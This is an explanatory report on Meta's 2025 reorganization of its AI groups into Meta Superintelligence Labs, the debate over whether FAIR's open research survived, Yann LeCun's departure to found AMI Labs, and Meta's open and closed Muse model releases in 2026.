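# Meta's 2025 AI reorganization and FAIR's open research

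## FAIR and the reorganization of Meta's AI groups

Meta, then called Facebook, founded the Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) lab in 2013 to do long-term research on artificial intelligence and publish the results. Outside scientists could also run the lab's code and often download its trained models. In June 2025, Meta moved FAIR into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which aims to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Staff cuts followed in October. News outlets reported that FAIR's papers had to pass a new internal review. Yann LeCun, who had co-founded the lab, left the company.

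People disagree about whether open research at Meta survived the reorganization. Some say it ended in 2025. Meta says it remains open and points to the models it continues to release. Others say FAIR had already been losing influence inside the company for years, and the reorganization mostly made that visible. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "open", which people apply to research papers, downloadable models and safety reports.

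### An academic lab inside a product company

The F in FAIR first stood for Facebook, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, and Meta later changed it to "Fundamental". LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, ran the lab in its early years and stepped down as director in 2018, but stayed on as Meta's chief AI scientist. Joelle Pineau, a computer science professor at McGill University, became the lab's director in 2023, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.

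Glover (2025) wrote in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* that FAIR had always worked more like an independent academic lab than a tightly integrated part of Meta. One example is DINO, a family of vision models that learn to recognize visual patterns from raw images without human labels. FAIR researchers developed it over several years and several versions. Its users include a company that screens fetal hearts, a laboratory that studies human tissue, and a firm working on cancer. Meta also used it with the World Resources Institute, an environmental organization, to estimate the height of forest canopies. Another FAIR team works on chemistry and has released OMol, a large dataset on molecules, along with models that make predictions at the level of atoms. These projects have no obvious direct link to selling advertising.

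Meta's GenAI group built Llama, the family of large language models behind the Meta AI assistant, and had to keep up with OpenAI and Google. Meta broke the group up in the spring of 2025. According to Glover, a team named AGI Foundations came out of GenAI that May and took over the development of Llama. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks.) Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* lists three main AI teams just before MSL was formed: FAIR, an AI products group, and AGI Foundations.

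Outsiders could easily confuse FAIR with the group that developed Llama, partly because of Pineau. She led FAIR, but the Associated Press described her as the face of Meta's "open-source" approach and gave Llama as the main example. A change in how Meta releases Llama therefore looks like a change at FAIR, and vice versa, even when only one of them has happened.

### Papers, code, data, weights and safety reports

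A lab can open up its work in several ways, and each lets outsiders do something different.

A paper describes a method and its results. Other researchers can criticize it and, if it has enough detail, try to repeat the work. Code is the software that trains, runs or scores a model. With the code, a second team can check that the method does what the paper reports, and can build on it without first rebuilding it. Data is the material researchers use to train or test a model. Companies tend to withhold data even when they release everything else, though FAIR's chemistry team made a dataset one of its main products.

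Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, adapt it to a new task or examine its inner workings. On its website, Meta gives the example of SYNAPS-I, a project that Berkeley Lab leads with four other American national laboratories (Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC) to analyse images from X-ray and neutron experiments. Experts can take weeks to mark out the structures in a single dataset of these images. The project's software does this with two models whose weights Meta released, DINOv3 and Segment Anything Model 3, which picks out objects in a picture.

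People who download a model's weights may still not know how the company made it, because open weights can come without the training data, the training code or a detailed paper. "Open weights" therefore describes most of what Meta has released as "open source" more accurately. "Open research" is better reserved for publishing methods and results, usually with code. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the company's products or API.

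A model safety report describes the safety tests a company ran on a particular model and their results. A safety framework contains the company's general rules on which severe risks to test for and which results would block a release. Neither requires the model to be open. A company can publish a long safety report on a closed model, or release a model's weights while saying almost nothing about testing. Both documents also differ from safety research, which is published work on preventing, detecting or measuring harm from AI systems. A paper on how attackers trick AI agents adds to shared knowledge about such attacks, but only a test of Meta's latest model can show whether that model resists them.

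These forms of openness can move in opposite directions at the same company in the same year. A lab may publish fewer papers while its parent company releases more model weights, or it may keep publishing while the company stops releasing the weights of its flagship model.

### From Pineau's resignation to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave Meta at the end of May, after eight years there. She wrote that as the race for AI accelerated, it was time to "create space for others to pursue the work". Rob Fergus, who returned to Meta that spring from Google's AI lab DeepMind, took over her post, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*.

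Problems with Meta's AI products set off the larger reorganization. The company released its Llama 4 models the same month, April, and they disappointed. Critics accused Meta of publishing benchmark figures that made the models look more competitive than they were. Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the family. It also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all did. Fortune (2025) listed these failures as the background to what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did next. The reorganization would also change FAIR, although the lab was no longer responsible for Llama.

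In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels the data other firms use to train their models. As part of the deal, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta. Fortune (2025) noted that Scale claimed to serve every leading large language model, including those of Meta's rivals, so Wang arrived with a broad view of how the industry trains its systems. In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) observed that Meta had chosen someone who was not a computer scientist to lead all its AI work. She thought the choice might be unpopular with the company's many AI researchers, a number of whom had already left.

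Zuckerberg announced the new division, MSL, in a memo to staff on 30 June 2025. It would include "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", together with a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, an investor who had run the software site GitHub, would work with him and lead AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also introduced eleven new researchers and engineers. Seven had worked on OpenAI's models, and the others came mostly from Google, with one from Anthropic. He described them almost entirely by the commercial models and systems they had helped to build.

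In the memo, which Fortune printed in full, Zuckerberg mentioned FAIR once, in the list of teams. He promised to continue with Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and to "get to the frontier in the next year or so". He did not mention publishing research or say whether the coming models would be open. These omissions are limited evidence, since the memo's main purpose was to introduce new colleagues. But Zuckerberg also used it to move FAIR, an academic-style lab, into a division with a product goal, and he did not assure its researchers that they could go on publishing as before.

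In late July, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, one of the eleven, as MSL's chief scientist. Zhao had co-authored the original ChatGPT research paper and was a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had been "our lead scientist from day one". LeCun was already Meta's chief scientist. He would now keep that title only for FAIR and report to Wang, according to a source cited in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025). This left LeCun, the company's most famous researcher, as chief scientist of one lab within the division, while Zhao, a specialist in training language models, held the senior scientific post above or at least alongside that lab.

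### Wang's memo of 19 August

The first version of MSL lasted seven weeks. On 19 August 2025, Wang sent staff a memo splitting the division into four groups, and it leaked within a day. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) confirms the date of the memo.

| Group | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Train Meta's largest models |
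| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Long-term research, and ideas for TBD Lab's models |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Turn models and research into consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Build the computing clusters, data systems and developer tools |

TBD Lab kept its placeholder name, which stands for "to be determined". Wang described the lab as "a small team focused on training and scaling large models". Capital Brief, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that its leads would include several recent recruits from Google, Apple and OpenAI. Wang dissolved AGI Foundations, the team behind Llama. According to Glover's reading of the memo, the team's members would move to the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups, and TBD Lab was not listed as a destination. FAIR therefore stood to gain some Llama engineers, though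 how many moved is not public.

Accounts of the reporting lines differ slightly. Fergus, LeCun, Friedman and Ramani all came under Wang. This looks like a step down for Friedman, since Zuckerberg had presented him in June as Wang's partner. Glover listed Amir Frenkel, a former head of AGI Foundations, as joint leader of MSL Infra with Ramani. *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts* (Chang and Wang) lists Ramani as sole leader and places Frenkel on unspecified strategic projects, as does Outlook Business. Glover noted that Zhao was the only senior figure the memo did not place under Wang. But Wagner had already reported in July that Zhao would answer to Wang, and *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) lists him among the leaders who did. The most likely explanation is that Wang saw no need to repeat this in the memo.

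Within FAIR, Fergus ran operations and LeCun guided the long-term research, according to ETCentric.

The memo's passage on FAIR's purpose matters most for open research. *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) quotes it from a copy of the memo. FAIR was to be "an innovation engine for MSL", and the division would aim to "integrate and scale many of the research ideas and projects from FAIR" in the larger training runs at TBD Lab. A training run is the long and expensive computation that produces a model's weights. Under this arrangement, FAIR teams would test ideas at modest scale, such as new training methods or model designs, and TBD Lab would build the promising ones into Meta's biggest systems.

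Glover called this a major shift for a lab that had kept its distance from the rest of the company. Other outlets stressed continuity. Outlook Business wrote that FAIR would continue with longer-term projects and basic science, and The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* described it as still the company's main research hub. These accounts can both be right. Wang did not tell FAIR to drop its long-range work, and a researcher with a good idea might welcome the chance to try it with far more computing power than FAIR could offer. But the memo made TBD Lab an internal customer for FAIR's research, and TBD Lab's head was now the boss of FAIR's director. When an idea is useful to TBD Lab, Meta has a commercial reason to keep it secret, and that reason was weaker or absent while FAIR stood apart. The passages Field quoted do not mention publication, so the memo as reported neither restricted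 nor protected FAIR's papers.

Wang also had control over the lab's hiring. At about the same time, MSL stopped recruiting in all its teams, "with the exception of business critical roles", and Wang's staff met weekly to decide which posts qualified. Glover, citing the Wall Street Journal, added that transfers from elsewhere in Meta needed Wang's personal approval. FAIR therefore could not automatically replace a scientist who left that autumn. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the freeze and the new structure "mundane" and attributed them to ordinary planning after a burst of recruitment.

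The Information counted four reorganizations of Meta's AI groups in six months, while ETCentric counted three in three months. Between April and August, FAIR's staff saw their director leave, a new division form around them, and that division split. Wang conceded in the memo that such changes "can be disruptive" but argued that settling the structure would let Meta move faster over the long term.

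### FAIR in 2026

FAIR outlived the reorganization as a named lab, at least into the middle of 2026. The best evidence is Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (25 June 2026), which described an internal post about three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that sells security tools for AI systems, who were joining MSL with other members of their team. One of them, the AI security specialist Sanmi Koyejo, would report to Rob Fergus, whom Axios identified as the head of FAIR, "Meta's fundamental AI research lab". Fergus had also been the lab's director at the time of Wang's memo, ten months earlier. MSL had by then produced its first model, Muse Spark, which Meta unveiled in April 2026 (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

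The other two founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, joined Nat Friedman's side of the division. Song is a well-known computer security researcher and professor at the University of California, Berkeley. She joined as vice president of AI research to help shape Meta's work on AI safety and security, according to Chow (2026) in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*.

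Song does not run FAIR, although Pineau did when she held the same title, vice president for AI research. Song reports to Friedman, who has headed AI products and applied research since he joined Meta in June 2025, and no report places FAIR under her. The arrangement puts the most senior safety researcher among the new arrivals closer to Meta's products than to its academic lab. This makes some sense because, according to the internal post, the hires were meant to help Meta ship AI products to billions of people and build more capable agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It is unclear how much of Song's work will appear as papers. Koyejo has a more natural route to publication at FAIR.

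Little is documented about FAIR after June 2026. In late July 2026, Meta's *Reimagining Independence*, an article about assistive robots at the University of Pittsburgh, praised outside use of the company's vision models. The menu on Meta's website then had an AI research heading with links to publications and to a public code collection still named "facebookresearch". These pages hint at continuity but don't prove it, since a company can keep them up whatever happens to the team behind them. It is unconfirmed whether FAIR still had its name, its director and its place in MSL in December 2026, or how many people work there.

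## The view that open research at Meta has ended

On this view, FAIR could do open basic research because its scientists chose their own problems and published what they found. MSL gave control over both to people whose job was to build products and large language models, and the scientists who depended on that freedom left. A lab called FAIR may survive and even keep publishing papers, but without the conditions that made it an open research lab.

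Hardly anyone has set out the argument in full. Its parts come from FAIR employees who spoke anonymously to reporters, from journalists who cover the field, and above all from LeCun. In June 2026, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, the journalist Steven Levy put a version of it to him, saying that people no longer looked to Meta as the company carrying the torch for openness. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun answered, "Carrying the PyTorch", a pun on the free software library for building neural networks that began at Facebook. Levy was talking about models and LeCun about code, so the exchange doesn't settle what happened to FAIR's papers.

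LeCun has also been more careful than some people who cite him. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had gone from very open to very closed and that Anthropic had always been closed. He said only that it remained to be seen what Meta would do.

### Why freedom to publish mattered to FAIR

When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun set three conditions, according to Heikkilä's Financial Times interview *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*: he would keep his job at New York University, he would not move to California, and the new lab would make its results public. Zuckerberg agreed. Because publication was a condition of FAIR's founding, people who hold this view see any new limit on it as a change in the kind of lab FAIR is.

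LeCun argues that publishing helps the whole industry. He pointed out to MIT Technology Review that attention, the technique language models use to work out which parts of a text are relevant to one another, came from a paper written at the University of Montreal. The rest of the industry then built on it. He expects progress to slow now that the big companies are becoming less open. But Meta pays for FAIR's research, and its rivals can read it for free. The Information reported that Meta spent much of 2025 pushing FAIR to do more for its products and to put less effort into sharing work outside the company, where competitors could use it.

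The other half of the premise is that researchers choose their own problems, and LeCun had already seen one famous lab decline. He worked at AT&T's Bell Labs in the late 1980s and 1990s, when money there seemed unlimited. A corporate shake-up then cut the lab's funding and split it among several subsidiaries, and he went back to academia. At VivaTech, he described a milder change at FAIR. He said that Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, supported his research on world models, which learn how the physical world behaves. But FAIR was drawn into the short-term goals of TBD Lab, which Zuckerberg set up in 2025 to connect FAIR with the Llama organization. LeCun also told MIT Technology Review, without saying when it happened, that Meta had got rid of FAIR's robotics group, which he considered a strategic mistake.

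Before the reorganization, LeCun, FAIR's best-known scientist, already reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, according to Fortune (2025). He apparently kept his freedom under a product executive, which fits the argument poorly. If MSL made a difference, it was because Wang, unlike Cox, ran a lab that wanted FAIR's ideas for its own models.

### From a remark in September to a resignation in November

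In September 2025, LeCun said to colleagues that perhaps he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist, two people told The Information. The outlet connected this with a new requirement that FAIR's papers pass an additional review.

This is the best evidence that limits on publishing drove LeCun out, but it is weaker than it first looks. The Information wrote that "the changes" bothered him, just after describing both the extra review and the push toward product work, so he may have objected to either or both. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* added another cause, Zhao's appointment as MSL's chief scientist. The Decoder also attributed the rule to six sources, but in The Information's report two people described the rule, and six said that some FAIR members saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. LeCun was also talking about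 giving up a post at FAIR, not about leaving Meta to found a company.

By 11 November the Financial Times had reported that LeCun planned to leave, and Fortune wrote that he was in early talks to raise money for a start-up. LeCun later told Heikkilä that the leak "pushed us to accelerate the calendar". On 19 November he told Meta's staff in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year. Meta planned to become a partner of the new company but had not settled the details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

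LeCun posted a warm public announcement the same day, writing that "The creation of FAIR is my proudest non-technical accomplishment" (quoted in VCPost, 2025). He wanted to continue Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), the research program he had pursued for several years with colleagues from FAIR and New York University, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reported. He said he was doing so outside Meta because an independent company would "maximise its broad impact" (quoted in Capital Brief). The published extracts contain no complaint about Meta's rules on papers, but people seldom air grievances in a farewell post, and LeCun expected to work with Meta after he left.

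### What LeCun told the Financial Times

LeCun was much blunter over lunch with Heikkilä in Paris, in an interview published at the start of January 2026. Most of the headlines concerned Llama 4. LeCun said the "results were fudged a little bit". The team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks and published the best score on each. Readers would assume that a single model had earned all the scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, had earlier blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' trouble in reproducing the results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

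LeCun was a senior insider, but he said in a May 2026 interview, summarized in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, that he had no technical influence on Llama. The Decoder reported that he had a part in the first version and almost none afterwards. His admission matters when judging how far to trust Meta's published scores, but it has little to do with whether FAIR's scientists could publish.

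The interview also contains the line that people quote most often as proof of an exodus. LeCun said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole GenAI organization. "A lot of people have left," he added, and predicted that more would. Particle.news summarized this as a warning that many researchers had left or planned to. In context, LeCun was describing GenAI, the group that built Llama, rather than FAIR, so the quotation doesn't support the claim that FAIR's researchers left.

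LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", though he added that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know. But he said Wang had "no experience with research" and no sense of what attracts researchers to a place or drives them away. This is the closest LeCun came in the interview to saying that MSL had put research under the wrong people.

Heikkilä then asked LeCun how he felt about having Wang as his manager. LeCun replied that Wang was not telling him what to do, and added, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." So by his own account, he kept his freedom to choose problems until he left. But LeCun is a Turing Award winner, and a scientist two years into the job probably couldn't say that to a new boss, so his case may understate the reorganization's effect on the rest of the lab.

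### How much of his case concerns openness

LeCun has explained himself several times since the autumn of 2025, with a different emphasis each time.

| Occasion | Reasons or criticisms | Where publishing comes in |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, remarks to colleagues (The Information) | Changes at FAIR, including the extra review and the push toward products | One of the changes, as his colleagues told it |
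| 19 November 2025, public post (Capital Brief) | More impact from an independent company | Absent from the published extracts |
| January 2026, Financial Times (Heikkilä) | Internal politics, the focus on language models, industrial uses that Meta did not want | Only as a condition of joining in 2013 |
| January 2026, MIT Technology Review | Research that never became products, the end of the robotics group | A complaint about the American industry, with Meta left undecided |
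| June 2026, VivaTech (French Tech Journal) | Short-term goals at FAIR | "Talk of restricting publications", in the journal's paraphrase |

Nearly all of this involves a scientific disagreement over whether language models can reach human-level intelligence. LeCun considers them useful but thinks they cannot reach it, because they cannot predict what their actions will do in the physical world. His alternative, an architecture called JEPA, learns a simplified representation of what happens in a video and makes predictions within it, ignoring unpredictable details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg liked this work, but that the people Meta had hired for its superintelligence effort were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning convinced that larger language models would reach human-level intelligence.

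That disagreement did raise a question of openness, but it was about whether a prominent employee could criticize the company's strategy in public, not whether Meta would allow a paper to be published. LeCun said that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop telling the world that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He refused, citing his integrity as a scientist. Most large companies would find such an employee awkward, including ones that publish a lot of research.

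Taken at face value, LeCun's answer about Wang suggests that the reporting line mattered less to him than to the reporters who asked about it. When he said that staying had become politically difficult, he meant politics inside the company. The Decoder pointed out that LeCun opposed Donald Trump while Zuckerberg had moved closer to the Trump administration, but LeCun did not give Heikkilä that as a reason for leaving.

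He did give her a commercial reason, which was that world models had possible uses in jet engines and heavy industry, and these did not interest Meta. TechCentral.ie similarly reported that he thought Meta was too concerned with short-term gains and catching up with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and had no room for what he wanted to do.

Publishing was therefore probably a real but secondary grievance. LeCun would quite plausibly have left Meta over language models even if FAIR's rules on papers had never changed.

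### Other departures from FAIR

David Fan worked at FAIR for about two years before joining AMI Labs, LeCun's new company, as a founding member of its New York office. In a LinkedIn post reproduced by French Tech Journal, he wrote that joining FAIR had once "felt like a pipe dream" and that his time there was "the most rewarding of my professional life so far". He said he had become a better researcher there and had released models openly for the first time in his career, including V-JEPA 2, which applies LeCun's architecture to video. He said he was moving because he wanted to build AI that understands the real world and to help shape a research agenda and culture from the beginning.

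Fan did not write that FAIR had changed, though someone who believes that open research at Meta has ended could say he was describing what FAIR used to be. The appeal of a new company run by people he admired is enough to explain his move.

Michael Rabbat and Pascale Fung, both of FAIR, also joined AMI Labs. Fung became its chief research and innovation officer, according to Particle.news, whose account of the launch does not give the founders' reasons for changing jobs. Some of their colleagues had left Meta long before the reorganization. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, had worked with LeCun at Meta but came to AMI Labs from Nabla, a French health care AI company he had co-founded. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, had moved from FAIR to New York University years earlier. AMI Labs' staff list is therefore a poor measure of how many people the reorganization drove out.

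Meta laid off other researchers, including Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, when it cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, according to DoNews' *杨立昆*, a Chinese news feed on LeCun. A layoff is not evidence that a scientist found the lab too restrictive. It may be better evidence of Meta's priorities than a resignation, since the company made the decision, but it concerns how much basic research Meta wanted to fund, not whether it would let researchers publish the results.

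The named departures are important, especially LeCun's, but there are few of them. Those who publicly explained why they left did not say it was because they could no longer publish, apart from LeCun's remark at VivaTech. Pineau, who is sometimes added to the list, announced her resignation three months before MSL existed.

### AMI Labs and its promise to publish

Paris-based AMI Labs is named after LeCun's research program and pronounced like the French word for "friend". LeCun is executive chair and has kept his post at New York University. He told Heikkilä that he was too disorganized and too old to be a chief executive. On 10 March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The backers included Bezos Expeditions, according to Particle.news, and the Singaporean investment company Temasek,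 according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency.

AMI Labs expects no revenue soon. Particle.news and VKTR both reported that it has promised to publish its research and release a substantial amount of its code as open source. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reported only that the company would publish papers and open "some" of its technology. Under either version, AMI Labs could withhold whatever it considers most valuable. VKTR called the promise notable but expected it to be tested, and LeCun's own account of OpenAI's history is a good reason to wait and see whether the company keeps it.

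So far there is little evidence by which to judge this view. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described a group of preprints from late May 2026, with a mathematical proof about what JEPA models aim to learn and evidence that current ones remain brittle. It credited them to LeCun's "circle", which could equally mean his company or his students and collaborators at the university. Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec, lists another publication, EB-JEPA, on its page for LeCun. EB-JEPA is an open-source code library with small worked examples for people who want to train such models. Fan and Rabbat co-wrote it. If they did so before leaving Meta, it counts as open research from FAIR on LeCun's favorite subject.

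LeCun told Wired in March that AMI Labs' first models would come "quickly", according to SiliconANGLE. It is unconfirmed whether the company had released a model, or a paper under its own name, by December 2026.

### Founders' interests and missing papers

The obvious objection to this testimony is that LeCun had a company to promote. Within a month of his announcement, AMI Labs was seeking investors at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). His claims that the big laboratories have become closed and are stuck on the wrong technology were also reasons to fund his company. Openness was part of the pitch, and LeCun told MIT Technology Review that many venture capitalists like it because the small companies they invest in cannot afford to train their own models and depend on open ones.

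He also had reasons to be kind to Meta. It was a prospective partner, and he said in the same interview that it could be AMI Labs' first customer. This may be why he praised FAIR's research as extremely successful and insisted that he bore no grudge, so it is hard to say whether he exaggerated the trouble at FAIR or played it down. The September remark is less open to the objection because he made it privately to colleagues two months before he announced a company. But he may already have been planning one, and the public knows of the remark only through unnamed sources.

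A second objection would hold even if every word were sincere. Resignations show that people were unhappy, but they don't show that Meta suppressed papers. Neither LeCun in his interview with Heikkilä nor Fan in his post named a paper, dataset or model that Meta had stopped them from releasing. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that suppression leaves few traces, because a researcher who expects a refusal may never write the paper, and a former employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement. But if we should expect silence whether or not Meta blocks papers, then silence is not evidence that it does.

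The departures could still shrink open research at Meta even if no one blocks publication, because LeCun, Fan and Rabbat will now write their papers elsewhere. FAIR loses those papers, but the public will still be able to read them unless AMI Labs breaks its promise to publish.

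## Meta's view that it remains open, and the models it has released

Meta says it never stopped being open. It says that its researchers can still publish and that it still gives away capable models, although it has become more selective about which ones. By December 2026 it had released the weights of two models in its new Muse family and was keeping its most advanced one closed. It has described their training too generally for anyone to repeat the work.

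### A spokesperson's denial and Zuckerberg's letters

Meta's one direct statement about research papers came after The Information reported in autumn 2025 that FAIR's papers faced an extra review. A Meta spokesperson replied that research was a main pillar of MSL and that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". The quotation comes from heise online's *FAIR*, an English translation of a German article, so the original wording may have been slightly different. The denial is narrow, because a company can add a review, hold a paper for months or ask for cuts without preventing anyone from publishing, and in the quoted words the spokesperson doesn't dispute that there was a new review.

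Zuckerberg has said far more about models. In a 2024 blog post he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread access, keep power from concentrating in a few companies and make AI safer. On a podcast the same year, however, he said that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to open-source a model (Fortune, 2025). At the end of July 2025, a month after MSL's founding, he published a letter setting out the goal of "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and works for each user. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

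*The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg signed on 10 August 2026, is the fullest statement of Meta's view and is mostly about power. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He made the same argument about computer security and business. He therefore wants many people and companies to have AI agents that compete with and check one another, so "the most dangerous scenario" would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

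Zuckerberg wrote that Meta remained "strongly supportive" of open source and added, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". The word "resume" implies that there had been a gap, and "some" limits the promise. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* counted at least 16 references to open source in the essay. But Zuckerberg did not mention FAIR or publishing research. The open scientific models he praised came from Biohub, a biology project he started with his wife, Priscilla Chan.

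### The case for releasing only some results

Competition is one reason for holding things back. Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing against government rules that might delay American models, but the same reasoning extends easily to published research, which rivals can read for free. By October 2026, Wang was saying publicly that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

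This reason applies to the recipe for a language model that competes with ChatGPT, but hardly to a method for measuring forests or a dataset on molecules, and FAIR has produced plenty of work of that kind.

Meta's other reason is severe risk. A company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone who runs the model privately can skip the filters the company uses on its own service. Meta seems to take this seriously. Its PyTorch team wrote in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that Meta gave the open model additional safety training so that it would resist misuse without those filters. The argument is about models with dangerous skills, such as helping someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, so it gives no reason to withhold a list of training data.

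In the same essay, Zuckerberg also made arguments that fit awkwardly with his call for caution. He warned that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralization. He also said that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people find and fix their flaws. He cited a recent security incident at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in which the company relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities.

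The rest of the case is that wide access matters more than complete disclosure. Very few people will ever download a large model, let alone read a paper about one, so a free assistant could well do more for most people than a technical report. Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people, with an auction to set the price of extra computing power.

But this kind of access does little for researchers, because using a product reveals almost nothing about how the company built it. It also fits poorly with Zuckerberg's worries about power. Someone who relies on an agent running on Meta's servers depends on Meta's prices and rules, unlike someone with a copy of the weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg offered open source as the way to stop a few companies from controlling AI, but in 2026 his main remedy was a Meta product, with open models supporting it.

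### The Muse models from April to October 2026

| Model | Released in 2026 | Terms for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed; Meta's own apps and a private preview for selected partners |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed; paid access for developers |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed at first; Meta opened a modified version in October |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open weights under a standard open-source licence |
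| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Meta undecided about the weights at release |
| Muse Wonder | By October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open weights under Meta's own licence, with commercial limits |

Meta did not release the weights of the first Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called it a closed model whose design and code would not be public, and a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. People could use it through the Meta AI app and website, but only selected partners could build on it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which developers could buy access to. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, in a Threads post quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta's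 Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Safety alone doesn't easily explain the decision. Meta reported in its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that the model fell within safe margins for every severe risk it had measured, "given its deployment context". That context was a closed service, and the same model might have looked riskier as a download.

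Meta first charged businesses for access to one of its models in July, with version 1.1, according to Quartz (2026). It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Zuckerberg said this was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. Selling access gave Meta a reason to keep its models private that it had not had with Llama, because customers who can download a model may never need to pay Meta for it.

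Version 1.2 followed in August with a cheaper "Contributor" tier, described in Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, for customers who let Meta train its models on their prompts and the responses they receive. These customers learn no more about how the models work than customers who pay full price.

Meta announced Muse Glimmer, the first open model in the family, on the day of Zuckerberg's essay. It has 30 billion parameters and is distilled from Muse Spark, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate that larger model. Meta billed it as "one of the highest-performing models of its size", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Its licence, Apache 2.0, is common for open-source software and lets anyone use, change and sell the model on light conditions. A Hugging Face user, arpecious, for example, has used that freedom in *Optime-30B*, which offers a model under a new name with Meta's description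 of Glimmer still attached.

On the same day, Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". It released Muse Spark 1.3, then its most capable model, before doing so. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. Wang described 1.3 as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin cautioned that such comparisons are hard to check.

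Meta released Muse Spark Open, the open version of 1.2, on 15 October, nine weeks after promising it. By then Meta was giving away the previous version of its model while selling a newer one. The interval is close to the two-month lead that Zuckerberg considered valuable, though this may be a coincidence, since Meta also had to do the extra safety training. According to PyTorch, the open model shares its base model with 1.3, so the two differ mainly in their later training. Outsiders therefore received a model fairly close to Meta's best in September.

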